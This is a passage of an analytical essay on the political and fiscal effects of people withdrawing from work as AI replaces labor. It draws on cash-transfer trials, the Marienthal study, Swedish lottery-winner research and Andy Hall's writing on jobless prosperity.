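The political effect depends on whether people leave before or after machines can replace them. If they withdraw while employers still need them, labor becomes scarcer and those who remain can strike more effectively. China's campaign against "lying flat" suggests that its government still regards withdrawal as a threat. But once machines can do the work, a person who left willingly has no more leverage than one who was dismissed. What people own then matters more, because a government can stop a payment more easily than it can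 confiscate shares, at least where courts protect property.

The Dhaka pilot is a small example of this dependence. Its organizers had planned 18 months of payments, but the payments stopped after seven because the British government, which funded them, cut the program's budget. Unlike the Dhaka recipients, people receiving a national dividend could vote in the elections of the country that paid them, but they might still be outvoted.

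### Resentment from people who work

People with jobs may object to supporting others who have chosen not to work. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, asked more than 2,000 American adults whether people without disabilities should have to work or look for work to receive welfare. Seventy-five percent were in favor, 45 percent strongly, and 22 percent were opposed, according to *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed that argues against unconditional payments. The op-ed also cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which two-thirds of Americans, including 64 percent of Democrats, supported such a requirement. In Wisconsin, almost 80 percent of voters backed a ballot measure supporting a similar requirement that year.

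These polls are good evidence that work requirements are popular, but they do not measure resentment. Some people may support a requirement because they think work is good for the recipients. The questions are also about welfare, which many people think of as help for the poor at other people's expense. A dividend that everyone receives may seem more like a return on common property. Alaska, a mostly Republican state, has paid its oil dividend for decades without requiring anyone to work. The op-ed itself notes that Elon Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump had called for the public to receive money from AI or a stake in it, and that none had mentioned work requirements.

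Philosophers have argued about whether such resentment would be justified. Jon Elster objected in 1986 that most workers would see an unconditional income as a way for lazy people to exploit hard-working ones. In a 1991 essay on whether society should feed people who surf all day, Van Parijs answered that good jobs are scarce and give their holders an advantage others would like. People who give up their claim to a job leave more for those who want one, so they are owed something in return. This reply works well when many people are competing for a few jobs, but badly for a nurse whose early retirement leaves patients waiting, because others would rather she had kept her job.

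The political effects would depend largely on who pays for a basic income. Suppose a tax on workers funds $12,000 a year for every adult. If 62 percent of adults work, each worker pays about $19,400 and gets $12,000 back, a net cost of about $7,400. If only half work, the net cost rises to $12,000. Each person who quits raises the cost for those who still work, which gives them a reason to quit too or to vote against the payments. If machine profits fund the payments instead, workers don't bear this cost, and the main complaint would be about fairness rather than money.

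Receiving unconditional cash does not seem to make people defend idleness. In the trial in Texas and Illinois, recipients scored 2 percent higher than the control group on an index of how much they valued work, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes towards work. They were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In interviews, some who had found jobs credited their own effort and contrasted themselves with people who would waste the money. A recipient named Kenzie said her ex-husband "wouldn't have done anything good with this opportunity".

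OpenResearch takes this as evidence that when recipients worked less, it was not because they cared less about work. That is plausible, though the change is small, and the few who stopped working because of the money might feel differently. Still, the result counts against the simple prediction that people who get unconditional cash will form a political bloc in favor of everyone's right to live without working.

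### Anger or passivity

The best-known study of a community without work describes people who gave up on politics. The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in 1929 and 1930, and most families lost their wages. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel began to study the village in late 1931. They found mostly resignation, though many socialists at the time expected mass unemployment to make workers revolutionary. Membership of the Social Democratic Party had fallen by about a third. Subscriptions to its main political newspaper had fallen by 60 percent, though unemployed people could get it cheaply. Subscriptions to a lighter paper from the same party had fallen by only 27 percent. People had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even after the library stopped charging them.

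The people of Marienthal were also very poor, and their attitudes varied with their incomes. Families that the researchers called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult. Resigned families had 30, those in despair 25, and apathetic ones 19. The more likely explanation is that poverty wore people down, though despair may have made some families worse at managing money. Many villagers also risked losing their unemployment benefit if they took casual work. Marienthal strongly supports the view that losing work and having little money can make people passive, but it is weak evidence about people who leave work with a comfortable income.

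Jacobs, in *What is Work For?*, has a theory of why people might become angry even if the government replaces their pay. Using his symbols from earlier, a person who loses a job paying M and receives T is worse off by

α(M − T) + (N₁ − N₀)

A worker who loses her job loses both her income and what the job provided besides pay. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and would have quit if she were paid $66,000 a year not to work. If AI takes her job and the government pays her full salary, she is still worse off by the equivalent of $6,000 a year. Jacobs uses this remaining loss to explain earlier findings that automation increased support for right-wing populist parties and that generous welfare did not seem to prevent it.

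By the same formula, people who leave voluntarily should have no such grievance, because they accepted a payment worth at least as much to them as the job. The theory therefore predicts a backlash from displaced workers but not from people who withdrew, unless they misjudged how they would feel or the government later cut the payment. A cut could cause considerable anger, because many who withdrew could not easily get their old jobs back.

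Jacobs's survey offers limited support for the theory. He asked 1,498 British workers whether "the economic and political system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful". Workers who thought AI would probably replace their own job were not clearly more likely to agree, but those who expected it to harm jobs in their industry were. A rise of one standard deviation in expected harm went with a rise of 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations in agreement, depending on what people valued about work. The differences are modest, and Jacobs's full statistical model explains only about 8 percent of the variation in the answers.

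If the theory is right, workers who value their jobs for reasons besides pay should react most strongly. On the "rigged" question, the difference between them and transactional workers could have been due to chance. Answers to a question asked in all four countries, about whether AI would harm national politics, support the theory more clearly. For each standard deviation of expected harm to their industry, transactional workers were 0.41 standard deviations more pessimistic about politics, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 in the other groups. But the politics and industry questions both asked people to rate AI's effects, so a gloomy person would tend to score high on both. Jacobs accepts that this inflates the link but argues that it cannot explain the differences between groups.

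Respondents who expected more harm from AI were not more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Among workers motivated by purpose or status, those who expected more harm to their industry were less likely to plan to vote for one. Among British workers who put purpose or pay first, those who expected more harm were somewhat more supportive of redistribution. The survey cannot establish causation, since people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI. Most respondents also still had jobs, so the results reflect fear of displacement rather than how people feel after leaving work.

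### Does money change people's political views?

The trial in Texas and Illinois is the best direct test of whether a regular income affects political behavior and attitudes. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on recipients' voting or political engagement. The results rule out an effect on turnout as large as the gap normally found between people whose incomes differ by that amount. Recipients' policy views, trust in government and support for democracy mostly stayed the same.

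There were a few exceptions. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own racial group and towards others, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and they thought better of their state's governor. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes suggests that the money improved people's mood, which made them think better of whoever was in office. These payments came from a non-profit, and OpenResearch thinks that government payments have had larger political effects in other studies because people give the government credit for them. A state dividend from AI profits might therefore win votes for the politicians who introduced it.

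Lottery winners provide evidence about larger sums. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, matched more than 400,000 Swedish lottery players to voting records. Winning did not make players or their children more likely to vote or run for office. In a survey of 3,362 players, 5 to 22 years after the draw, winners of large prizes were more hostile to taxes on wealth, real estate and inheritance. Each $100,000 moved their answers on capital taxes by 0.044 standard deviations. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would move them by nearly half a standard deviation. That figure is uncertain because the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude the very largest prizes.

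Winners' other views moved slightly to the right, but the changes could be due to chance. They did not become more convinced that success comes from hard work. Brännlund and colleagues cite an American study that also found large winners more hostile to estate taxes. They also cite British and American studies in which winners became more likely to identify with right-wing parties, though the American shift appeared only among people who had not previously registered with a party. Self-interest seems to explain the pattern well, since winners objected to the taxes that would fall on what they now owned.

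Payments from a casino on the Eastern Cherokee reservation in North Carolina lasted much longer than the trial. All adult members of the tribe could receive a share of the profits whether or not they worked, according to Brookings. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) found that the payments did not affect whether parents voted, but that children from poorer families that received the money were more likely to vote once they grew up. The Swedish study found no such effect, perhaps because fewer children there grow up in severe poverty. Recipients in Finland's basic income experiment also voted more, though the researchers who found this credited stronger social ties rather than the money.

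Together these studies suggest that a moderate unearned income is unlikely to turn adults into radicals or stop them from voting. They cannot show how leaving work affects people's politics, because few participants left. In Texas and Illinois, the money led 4 in 100 recipients to go without a job. Even if each of them had become 50 percentage points less likely to vote, turnout among all recipients would have fallen by only 2 points, which a trial of that size could easily miss. If most of a town stopped working, its unions and workplace friendships would also disappear, and people often get drawn into politics through others they know.

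### Taxes when earnings fall

A government loses revenue when people earn less, but the loss from modest withdrawal would be small compared with the cost of the payments, as in the cash trials. If paying $12,000 a year to every American adult lowered employment by 3.2 percentage points, the average in the largest pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, around 9 million people would stop working. If each of them had paid $8,000 a year in tax, the government would lose about $70 billion, or about 2 percent of the $3.3 trillion the payments would cost. This is a rough guide, since the participants in those pilots were poorer than the average American.

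When people leave work because they own capital, the government can tax their capital income instead of their wages. Brännlund and colleagues calculate that a Swede who wins $100,000 earns about $1,216 less from work the next year and $1,144 more from capital. At tax rates of about 30 percent on both, the state loses around $365 in tax on wages and gains around $343 in tax on capital income, so it nearly breaks even. The calculation leaves out the payroll contributions that Swedish employers pay, so the true loss is larger. The result also depends on taxing capital income as heavily as wages. At a 15 percent rate on capital income, the state would gain only about $172.

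People who live on wealth are likely to resist some of the taxes that would replace those on wages. Sweden's old wealth tax would have raised up to $803 a year from the same winner, more than twice the lost tax on earnings, but winners turned against that tax most. They did not become noticeably more hostile to the tax on capital income, so a government might find that one easier to keep. If a large share of voters retired on AI shares, a majority could oppose wealth taxes just when the state most needed them, though this is conjecture based on the measured change in winners' attitudes.

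Dependence on capital would also change whom the government has to please. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have to worry that they might move abroad or threaten to. No single worker has that leverage over a state that taxes 170 million of them. Oil states face less of this problem because oil fields cannot move.

### Jobless prosperity, or prosperity by choice

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall describes what could happen if AI displaced many workers while the economy boomed. In a normal recession, rich people lose money too. Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite along with farmers and the unemployed. If people lost their jobs to AI during a boom, voters would be angry at being shut out of the boom, and the winners would be richer and more powerful than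 ever. Hall's closest comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when politics took most of a century to adjust.

In May 2026, Hall argued that the real backlash against AI had not begun. AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues, and state bills on AI and work were modest. He predicted a backlash if unemployment rose by 2 percentage points and the public blamed AI. He called the 2-point figure arbitrary, but based it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A loss of 2 points would have changed the result in 2024. As Hall noted, these estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose in a weak economy, so they may not apply to a boom.

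Hall had expected demands of this kind to follow large job losses, but some have come sooner. By July, Sanders had announced legislation to give the public half of the largest American AI companies, although unemployment had not risen. His bill doesn't show that voters are in revolt, though it does show what some politicians want.

If many people left work by choice, Hall's warning sign of rising unemployment would fail, since unemployment could stay at 4 percent while participation fell by ten percentage points. It would also fail if displaced workers gave up looking for jobs, so anger could build without any rise in the official rate. Hall proposes that AI companies commit in advance to share profits once unemployment reaches a certain level. That commitment should therefore also depend on participation within each age group, on wages, and on how many people outside the labor force want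 a job.

Voters would probably want different things too. Hall expects displaced workers to demand bans on using AI in some industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much higher taxes on AI companies. People who had retired on AI dividends would lose money if such bans succeeded, so they would have good reason to support the technology and defend their payments, much as pensioners defend theirs. The main conflicts might then be over how large the dividend should be, who qualifies for it, and whether people who still do essential work should get more. No study has tested this, though the Swedish winners' views on wealth taxes suggest that people adjust some opinions to protect what they own.

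Voluntary withdrawal would also affect other voters differently than job loss does. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that people judge the economy partly by how others like them are doing. A neighbor who loses her job makes people worry about their own, but one who retires at 50 because she can afford to may make them hopeful, or envious if they own no shares.

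Hall doubts that AI companies can design a lasting settlement in advance, arguing that such bargains last when the affected groups have enough power to fight for them. This creates a timing problem for people who expect to live on AI income. They can strike only while employers still need them, but they have little reason to organize while they are content and the payments keep coming. A public that withdrew gradually and comfortably might never bargain for legal protection of its income, and would learn how much it needed that protection only if a later government tried to cut the payments.

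AI wealth is unlikely to reach everyone equally, so the most likely outcome is a mixture in which some people leave work rich and others cannot find jobs. A mother whose son has sent out hundreds of applications may read about AI engineers who retired at 35 and could resent both the companies that would not hire him and the people who no longer need to work.
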